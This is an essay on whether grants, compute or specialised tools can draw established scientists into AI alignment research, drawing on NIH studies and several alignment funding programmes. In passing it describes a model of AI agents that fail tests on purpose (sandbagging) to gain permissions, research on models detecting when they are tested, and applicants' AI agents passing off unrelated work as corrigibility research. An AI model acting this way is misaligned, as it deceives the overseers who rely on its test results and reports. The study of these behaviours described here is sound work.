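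He first measured the distance between topics, using the method that suggests related articles in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The software compares the text of two documents by multiplying each shared topic's weight in one document by its weight in the other, then adding up the results. A topic's weight rises the more often the document mentions it, and falls with the square root of the topic's frequency in the literature as a whole. If two papers share two topics and mention both equally often, a topic found in one paper in 10,000 adds 100 times as much to their similarity as a topic found in one paper in 100.

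Myers used the score to compare scientists' earlier publications with the aims of each competition. In the online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science*, he illustrates the scale with a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Her average next project would resemble a study of a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. A project one standard deviation closer to her past work would resemble a monkey trial of a dengue vaccine. A project one standard deviation further away would involve a method for monitoring genetic changes in viruses.

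Myers estimated that the virologist would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to choose the average project over the one closer to her own work. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes an early abstract that puts the increase at $1 million a year. The new project would still involve giving vaccines to monkeys. In *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a 30% change in a scientist's work would take about $4 million, more than any common NIH grant provides. These are expected sums, so a scientist with an even chance of winning would need a grant twice as large.

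The estimates come from a model of about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a competition. In the model, a scientist is more likely to apply if the subject is close to her past work or the prize is large, and less likely if she expects many rivals. Dividing the effect of closeness by the effect of money shows how much extra prize money would offset a less similar subject. In one version, an increase of one standard deviation in similarity raised the chance of applying about four times as much as an increase of one standard deviation in prize money. Without the adjustment for rivals, the ratio was nearly seven, because richer competitions attract more applicants, which makes the effect of money look smaller than it is.

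The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to the funded subject had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. An alignment funder with ten places might therefore do better to look for professors whose papers are already close to alignment than to offer everyone more money.

The estimate may overstate how much distance alone adds to the cost of moving. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted competitions to fill gaps in subjects with few active grants. If scientists avoid those subjects for other reasons, such as poor prospects of a result, the model could count part of that reluctance as a cost of moving. Pressure from Congress may instead steer competitions towards diseases where the scientific opportunities are good, which would bias the estimate downwards. Moves of equal distance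 can also differ greatly in cost. A single piece of biomedical equipment often costs over $100,000, whereas Brandt could study deception on the GPUs she already owns, though she would still lose time and specialised knowledge.

Myers's study is the most useful of the four for understanding established researchers, because only about a fifth of the applicants to the targeted competitions it covered were new investigators. Myers compared winners with applicants whose proposals were equally good but went unfunded because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. Winners published more, and their papers were closer to the target subject, but both effects faded after four to five years.

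Myers knew of no grant meant simply to let a scientist change her lab's focus, since funders almost always expect papers in return. The residencies at Anthropic and MATS come close, because they pay people while they learn. Myers and Tham found that longer hypothetical grants made tenured professors, but not other researchers, more willing to take risks. A longer commitment could therefore make a risky new topic more acceptable to a full professor like Brandt.

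Targeted grants can be worthwhile even when switching costs are high. Myers also found that more productive scientists pursued the targeted grants, which may more than offset the extra expense.

### Whether access can beat the cash price

Suppose Brandt's lab runs on $250,000 a year, and detecting concealed knowledge lies one standard deviation further from her past papers than the project she would otherwise choose. If the NIH estimate applied to her, she would need $1 million a year in expected funding to switch. The foundation's package is worth $100,000 a year, about an eighth of the extra $750,000. Changing topics may take less money in computer science than in biomedicine, but it would have to take much less for the package's monetary value alone to be enough.

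Kinect, a $150 sensor, brought thousands of people into motion sensing partly because each researcher could choose the use closest to her own work, whereas a targeted grant specifies the topic. Cheap tools can lead many researchers to change topics for little money because most of the changes are small and the new topics vary widely. An alignment funder wants researchers to move into one particular field, which for many of them is a larger change.

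Kinect also made it easier to switch to research on motion, because an engineer no longer needed years of experience with 3D images. Cash compensates a scientist for the effort of changing fields, but a good tool can remove part of that effort. This is the best argument for expecting access to achieve more than a grant of the same value. It applies to tools that replace missing expertise, such as software that lets a newcomer examine a model's internals without first learning to build such software. It applies much less to extra GPUs, which are most useful to people who already know what to do with them.

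### Why general-purpose compute steers so weakly

GPUs are useful for almost every topic in AI. If a foundation gives Brandt unconditional GPU time, both her alignment project and her compression work become more attractive. The gift pushes her towards alignment only if it helps that project more, and only by the difference. Suppose again that changing topic would cost her the equivalent of $25,000, and that she otherwise finds the topics equally appealing.

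| Offer | Worth to her in compression | Worth to her in alignment | Push towards alignment | Does she move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU time for any topic | $40,000 | $45,000 | $5,000 | No |
| The same GPU time, for alignment only | $0 | $45,000 | $45,000 | Yes |
| Test models with planted secrets, and software to examine them, for any topic | $2,000 | $30,000 | $28,000 | Yes |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds whenever an input is about equally useful in both fields. Compute given without conditions does steer people slightly towards research that uses a lot of it. Some of that research is on alignment, but much more of it is probably on making models more capable.

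Requiring that the compute be used for alignment makes it attractive only for that work, provided the funder can enforce the requirement. If Brandt can keep her old project and call it alignment, she gets GPU time worth $40,000 to her without changing topic, and most of her incentive to switch disappears. How often this happens depends on how programmes select and check their projects.

Giving the researcher the test models encourages her to switch to alignment even without conditions attached, because they are of little use in compression research. If the software also saves her months of learning, the cost of switching might fall from $25,000 to $15,000, which would make the offer even stronger.

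Few tools stay specialised, however. Microsoft designed Kinect for games, and within a few years researchers were using it in robotics, archaeology and medicine. Software that shows which parts of a network produce an answer could also help Brandt compress the network by finding parts to remove. A funder who relies on a tool to set the direction of research should therefore prefer one with few other uses, such as a collection of models with known faults. But people outside the field are less likely to notice a narrower tool or see why they might want it.

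Kinect is only a rough comparison for compute, because it replaced skill as well as lowering a price. The spread of open-weight models looks like a better one, because it gave academics something that only companies had possessed. But researchers everywhere could download the models at the same time, and ChatGPT was making language models fashionable in the same years. This makes it hard to find a comparison group that shows what AI researchers would have studied without open-weight models.

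Allocations of computing time would make a cleaner test. If a shared system such as NAIRR has too little capacity for all its good proposals, economists could compare applicants who received time with equally good applicants who did not, much as Myers did with NIH grants. They could see whether the winners' later papers moved towards the topics they had proposed. They would need to follow both groups for more than five years, because the NIH winners had drifted back within five.

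## Who has responded to alignment funding programmes

No alignment funder is known to have compared its winners with equally good applicants who were turned down, as Myers did for the NIH. Funders have published their terms, application counts and the names of some winners, and the first funded papers have begun to appear. These records show heavy demand and a few eminent scientists applying their existing methods to alignment, but they provide much less evidence about which part of an offer attracted people.

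### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute opened the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025, offering grants of £50,000 to £1 million per project, and closed applications six weeks later. The institute said recipients could also get cloud computing, API credits, and an alignment expert "to bounce ideas off throughout the project". Theorists might not want any cloud credits, but if sixty projects shared Amazon's £5 million of them equally, each would get about £83,000.

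Under the timetable, each shortlisted applicant had four weeks with a research sponsor, who would help improve the proposal before a separate panel judged it. For a newcomer, a month of conversation with someone who knew the field could have been valuable even if the panel turned her down.

The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about 7.5% of all applications and 59% of those shortlisted. New donors had raised the total funding from £15 million to £27 million, an average of £450,000 per project if all of it went to these 60. The recipients' fields included mathematics, economics and cognitive science.

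OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of that. It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that the gift did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of already vetted projects the fund could support. At the average grant size, the gift would pay for about 12 projects. The fund therefore had more proposals it wanted to support than it had money for, which is good evidence that cash was scarce at the margin but weaker evidence about compute. OpenAI also wrote that outsiders often find it hard to do work that requires frontier models and a lot of compute, and that independent teams were well placed to explore conceptual and theoretical ideas.

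Newcomers to alignment were welcome, but the application form asked for five relevant previous outputs, and reviewers scored the team's track record. An economist could meet that requirement with economics papers if the question was an economic one. The UK AI Security Institute had prepared for this with *Our priority research areas*, which divides alignment into questions for separate disciplines and advises readers to go straight to their own. There is no public figure for how many of the 60 winning teams were new to alignment.

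### Two economists and a theory of sandbagging

Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are among the most senior winners. They work on mechanism design, the study of rules, such as those of an auction, that lead people with private information to behave as the designer wants. The institute's economics agenda, *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, closely matched their work. It cited their joint papers from 2005 and 2019, and included the question of whether the methods in the 2005 paper could make safety measures robust to unforeseen actions by an AI system.

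Bergemann, Koh and Morris's first paper from the grant, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, appeared in September 2026. It models a person who must decide what an AI agent may do without knowing what the agent wants or is capable of. In the simplest version, the best action for the person equals θ, a fact about the world. If the agent takes action *a*, the person loses (*a* − θ)². The agent has a bias *b* and loses (*a* − θ − *b*)², so it prefers the action θ + *b*. If θ is 10 and the bias is 2, the agent chooses 12 and the person loses 4.

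The person can test the agent before setting its permissions. A capable agent can fail a test on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging, but a weak agent can't pass by pretending to be strong. If more capable agents are less biased, testing lets the person do as well as if she had known each agent's bias and ability from the start. If they are more biased, testing doesn't help her, and she does best to give every agent the same permissions.

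This is alignment research. AI agents are a new subject compared with the 2005 and 2019 papers, but Bergemann and colleagues use established methods, placing their approach in the tradition of both papers and building on other standard results in the field. The question was close to their existing work, and somebody had already formulated it in their field's terms.

Compute probably didn't motivate the move, because the paper consists of theorems. The intellectual motive it gives is that people increasingly let AI systems act for them while understanding little about what those systems want. It also acknowledges financial support from the institute. The public material doesn't show whether the two chaired professors would have written it without that support, though they could probably have found the time.

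### A physicist's optimiser

Eva Silverstein, a physicist at Stanford, won a grant with her colleague Surya Ganguli to make the training of AI models more predictable. Most optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training, work like a ball that rolls downhill with friction until it comes to rest, with lower ground representing fewer errors. Silverstein's method, Energy Conserving Descent (ECD), removes the friction and makes the ball heavier as the errors fall, so the ball slows down among good solutions and spends most of its time there. The theory predicts how likely training is to end at each level of error.

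Energy conserving descent (ECD) is older than the Alignment Project. *Improving Energy Conserving Descent for Machine Learning* (De Luca, Gatti and Silverstein, 2023) developed its theory and tested it against standard optimisers on a range of problems, but it still performed poorly on transformers. *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) traced this to directions in which a transformer's parameters can rotate without changing its output. The optimiser wasted energy moving in those directions. A small change to the network stopped this, and ECD became competitive with a leading optimiser on a model with 124 million parameters.

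That preprint is dated 2 February 2026, about five months after the Alignment Project's deadline. Silverstein and colleagues left tests on a wider range of model sizes to future work. The funded project will test ECD "at meaningful scale", including the same change to the network. So the grant partly funds the next step in research that was already under way.

The stated purpose differs, though. The preprint opens with the claim that better training methods could "further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence". The institute's summary gives the long-term goal as steering models towards safer outcomes, and the project will examine whether ECD can lead training to complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones. The grant will have added alignment research to existing work on optimisation if Silverstein and Ganguli put serious effort into that question, but it will have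 come closer to relabelling that work if they mostly measure speed and performance. Compute may well have mattered to them, since bigger tests need more of it, but it would have been just as useful if they had no interest in alignment.

Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, had already listed Ganguli among the recipients of a $15.7 million round for work that could help with AI alignment. For him, the later grant looks more like continued support than recruitment.

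### Grantees who were already in the field

The third project the institute singled out belongs to LawZero, a non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop AI that is safe by design. Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers in the world, already thought alignment was important and sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

Money can still increase the amount of alignment research by such people. The ELLIS Institute in Tübingen says its grant will pay five researchers to work full time for two years on models' ability to detect when they are being tested. If all five would otherwise have worked on something else, the grant added ten researcher-years of alignment research without changing any professor's mind. If three would have done the same research with other funding, it added four. Enabling research in this way may be a better use of a grant than converting one famous newcomer.

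### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

OpenAI made a more explicit attempt to attract newcomers in December 2023, when it announced $10 million in *Superalignment Fast Grants* for research on aligning AI systems more capable than people, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the deadline. Applicants needed no experience of alignment, and OpenAI wrote that it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field".

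Graduate students could apply to OpenAI for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and other research costs. OpenAI hoped to pay the research half directly to students so that they, not their universities, could decide how to use it. It also planned to invite winners to an online discussion group and to office hours with its researchers. In return, it asked for a short email each quarter and public results at the end.

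OpenAI offered students both $75,000 in income and $75,000 that could go towards GPUs, so an application did not show which of the two had attracted the student. If OpenAI had let applicants choose their own split, their choices would have shown how they valued one against the other.

Clayton reports in *UVA Professor Receives OpenAI Grant to Inform Next Generation AI Systems* that OpenAI received 2,700 proposals and funded 50, or 1.9%. If it spent the full $10 million on them, the average award was $200,000, the same amount that Yu Meng, an assistant professor at the University of Virginia, received. Meng planned to study how models can learn from incomplete or inconsistent human labels, and how training data made by AI compares with data made by people. Both questions matter for supervising very capable systems, but they are also ordinary questions in machine learning.

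A professor's name on a grant may not mean that the funding drew an established scientist into alignment, as an Oxford award shows. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the principal investigator was Philip Torr, who holds a research chair in computer vision and machine learning. But the core of the proposal was the research agenda of a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, and the grant paid for Venhoff's work. Torr also spoke of existing AI safety efforts in his group.

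No known figures show what share of the 50 winners were new to alignment, or how many still worked on it after their funding ended. The number of applicants is not much of a guide either. The AI Safety Fund, which AI companies and philanthropists set up in late 2023, also had a little over $10 million, but the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports just over 100 proposals in one of the fund's rounds. Funds of similar size can evidently attract very different pools of applicants, depending on the topics, the eligibility rules, the publicity and the effort an application takes.

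### Nominated academics and converted students

FAR.AI, a non-profit that does and funds AI safety research, has $12 million from Open Philanthropy for grants to academics and independent researchers. According to its *Grantmaking* page, it considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, because it has limited capacity to evaluate proposals. It planned to open public calls later.

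The page names four grantees. Nicholas Tomlin of Berkeley uses chess and Go, where machines already outplay people, to study how weaker systems might explain the decisions of stronger ones. Wenbo Guo of Santa Barbara builds automatic tests that attack a model's safeguards. Ashwinee Panda of Maryland works on making alignment harder to undo, and Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich studies attacks on AI systems, including poisoned training data and model theft. A computer security lab could do much of this work too, so the topics alone are not enough to tell who changed direction.

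Nomination saves a funder from reading 2,700 proposals, but experts tend to nominate people they already know. Someone like Brandt, who has never been to an alignment workshop, would probably not be nominated.

Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's philanthropy, backs the Alignment Project and also makes its own AI safety grants, which open the CAIS cluster to new applicants. Schmidt Sciences and CAIS could therefore both count the same professor as a success.

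In the clearest attempt at redirection, Open Philanthropy gave Princeton $500,000 over four years so that two of Elad Hazan's doctoral students could explore moving from optimisation algorithms to AI alignment. That is $62,500 per student per year, for course development and teaching as well as research. Because the grant named the old subject, the new subject and the people, it would be unusually easy to check whether the students moved by looking up what they published afterwards. The grant paid only for the students to move and did not require Hazan to change subject.

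### Relabelling and additionality on the application form

A funder can ask applicants directly about additionality. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* states that proposals to the institute's separate Challenge Fund, which gives up to £200,000 per project, should offer research that would not otherwise occur. But applicants have an incentive to write that their projects depend on the money, and they may believe it even when it is untrue.

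Relabelling is just as hard to spot. If Brandt proposed to check whether a model's safeguards survive compression, that could reflect a new interest in alignment, or it could be her next compression paper with one extra experiment. OpenAI advised its applicants to explain crisply why their work mattered for alignment, which is sensible advice but also helps applicants relabel existing projects convincingly.

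In *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications*, the manager of a small fund for research on corrigibility (roughly, an AI system's willingness to be corrected) describes a 2026 round with more than 100 applications. The manager judged about three quarters of them unpromising. Some seemed to come from people whose AI agents were trying to present an unrelated project as corrigibility research. Two came from proven academics whose references to the manager's own work looked superficial.

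The manager responded by judging the person more than the proposal, and by favouring relative outsiders who had shown an interest in corrigibility before the fund was announced. That should catch much of the relabelling, but it also makes redirection harder to achieve, because people with an earlier interest needed less redirecting. A funder that takes a chance on complete newcomers will be fooled more often. The manager would rather accept some fraud than take no risks, and thinks that moving one person from capabilities research to alignment for $25,000 would be worth far more than the project itself. But according to the same post, few people change path easily, and those who do are "prone to wandering off later".

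A grant's effect is also harder to judge when a project has several funders. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), a paper on one stage of model training, acknowledges money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, another funder. If either grant alone would have been enough, neither was necessary, although both funders can list the paper. If the project needed both, each funder can fairly say that it would not have happened without their grant. Either way, adding up the outputs that funders report would count the paper twice.

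### Comparing winners with near misses

People who apply for alignment grants differ from people who don't, so comparing winners with the average professor would mislead. Comparing them with applicants who narrowly lost would avoid much of this problem, because proposals ranked 60th and 61st are probably about equally good and the applicants equally keen.

An analyst would need the panel's scores to identify the applicants just above and just below the funding line. She would then measure what share of each person's published work concerned alignment before the competition and in the years after it. Suppose that share rises from 10% to 50% among winners and from 10% to 35% among near misses. The grants then account for only 15 points of the winners' 40-point rise, and the other 25 would have happened without them. Independent readers should judge the papers without knowing who won, since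 researchers can relabel other work by putting the word "alignment" in the abstract.

The Alignment Project has two such lines, one for the shortlist and one for the money, and it could have created others by drawing lots. They would measure different things:

| Comparison | What the first group received and the second did not |
|---|---|
| Last shortlisted and first rejected at that stage | Four weeks with a research sponsor, and a chance of a grant |
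| Last funded and first unfunded on the shortlist | The whole package of money, compute and expert help |
| Winners given extra credits and winners given the same value in cash, by lot | Compute in place of cash |
| Winners with and without a continuing expert adviser, by lot | A collaborator |

Only the last two rows would show the effect of each input separately. The existing records can't show this because the institute tailors each package to the project. Winners who received many GPU-hours will be those whose work needed them, so any difference between them and the theorists may come from the kind of research they do.

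Sample size is also a problem. Suppose 60% of winners and 40% of near misses are mainly doing alignment research five years later. An analyst would need about 95 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. The Alignment Project funded 60 projects and turned down 41 on its shortlist, and many of those were not close to the funding cutoff. Several funders would have to pool their records to get a large enough sample.

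The ranking may also be inconsistent, because the project's rules let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and some winners got their money through national partners. Amii (2026), a Canadian AI institute, reports that two of its researchers were among four in Canada whose projects were funded through a Canadian programme. OpenAI's late gift could help, because it paid for projects that had already passed review. If the institute running the project kept its ranking from before the money arrived, it could compare the dozen or so projects funded only because of the gift with those ranked just below them.

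Even a good study of this kind would cover only applicants, so it could not show whether a better offer would have attracted the many professors who never applied.

### Whether interest is scarcer than resources

Those professors may have stayed away simply because alignment did not interest them or they had never thought about it, rather than because they lacked compute or cash. *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment* (Gates, 2022) draws on conversations of 40 to 60 minutes with 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022. Nearly all had submitted papers to one of two leading conferences. Gates presented arguments that advanced AI could be dangerous and asked what they thought. Only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

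Of the 55 people with a recorded answer on whether they might work on alignment, 13 (24%) were potentially interested. This probably overstates interest, since Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If none of the 42 people without a recorded answer were interested, the share falls to 13%. Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. The uninterested mostly had other priorities and skills, or felt the problem was not theirs to solve.

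Gates concluded that researchers wanted to know which alignment problems lay close to their current work. They were thinking of adding a project, and few were considering a major change in their research. The economists' path into the field fits this closely. The fund's agenda offered the economists a question they could start on with the methods they had, which may have attracted them more than any credits did.

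Gates wrote to 86 of the researchers five to six months later, and 82 replied. About half (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% (around 12 people) said it led them to do something new at work. None of those 12 or so had expressed interest in alignment research during the interview, so stated interest may be a poor predictor of what people later do.

If each conversation took three hours of someone's time, including preparation, at $100 an hour, all 97 would have cost $29,100, or about $2,400 for each person who reported a new action. The foundation's package for Brandt costs $100,000 a year. The comparison overstates the case for conversations, because a new action could be as small as reading a paper, the researchers reported their own actions, and there was no comparison group of researchers Gates had not spoken to. It still suggests trying a conversation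 first.

The interviews also predate ChatGPT by nine months, and far more AI researchers must have heard of alignment by now. OpenAI received 2,700 proposals less than two years after the interviews, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that hardly anyone was interested. But those proposals came from people who were already interested and who lacked money. A lack of interest may still be the main obstacle for researchers who don't apply, and a larger grant won't change that if they never read about it.

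Predicting who belongs to which group is difficult. Gates planned to pay less attention to optimisation researchers, who had seemed less interested, but warned that the comparison between fields was too messy to trust. However, Silverstein's project and the Princeton students both came from optimisation.

### The missing second round

A professor thinking of changing fields needs to know whether there will be more money. When the institute announced the first winners in February 2026, it said the next round would open that summer. It later wrote that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

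The first grants were short. The UK AI Security Institute's *How to apply* gives one year as the default length, so a typical project that began in February 2026 would end in early 2027. The institute also normally pays monthly in arrears, after the researchers report on their milestones, so the university must cover the costs first.

OpenAI's programme also offered little certainty of continued support. The company said its student fellowship would initially last one year and hoped to continue it if it went well. No second round of the grants is known. The Princeton students, by contrast, had four years, enough for most of a doctorate.

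It is too early to say whether the Alignment Project's winners will stay in alignment research. If they return to their earlier fields as slowly as the NIH winners did, the trend may not be clear until about 2032.
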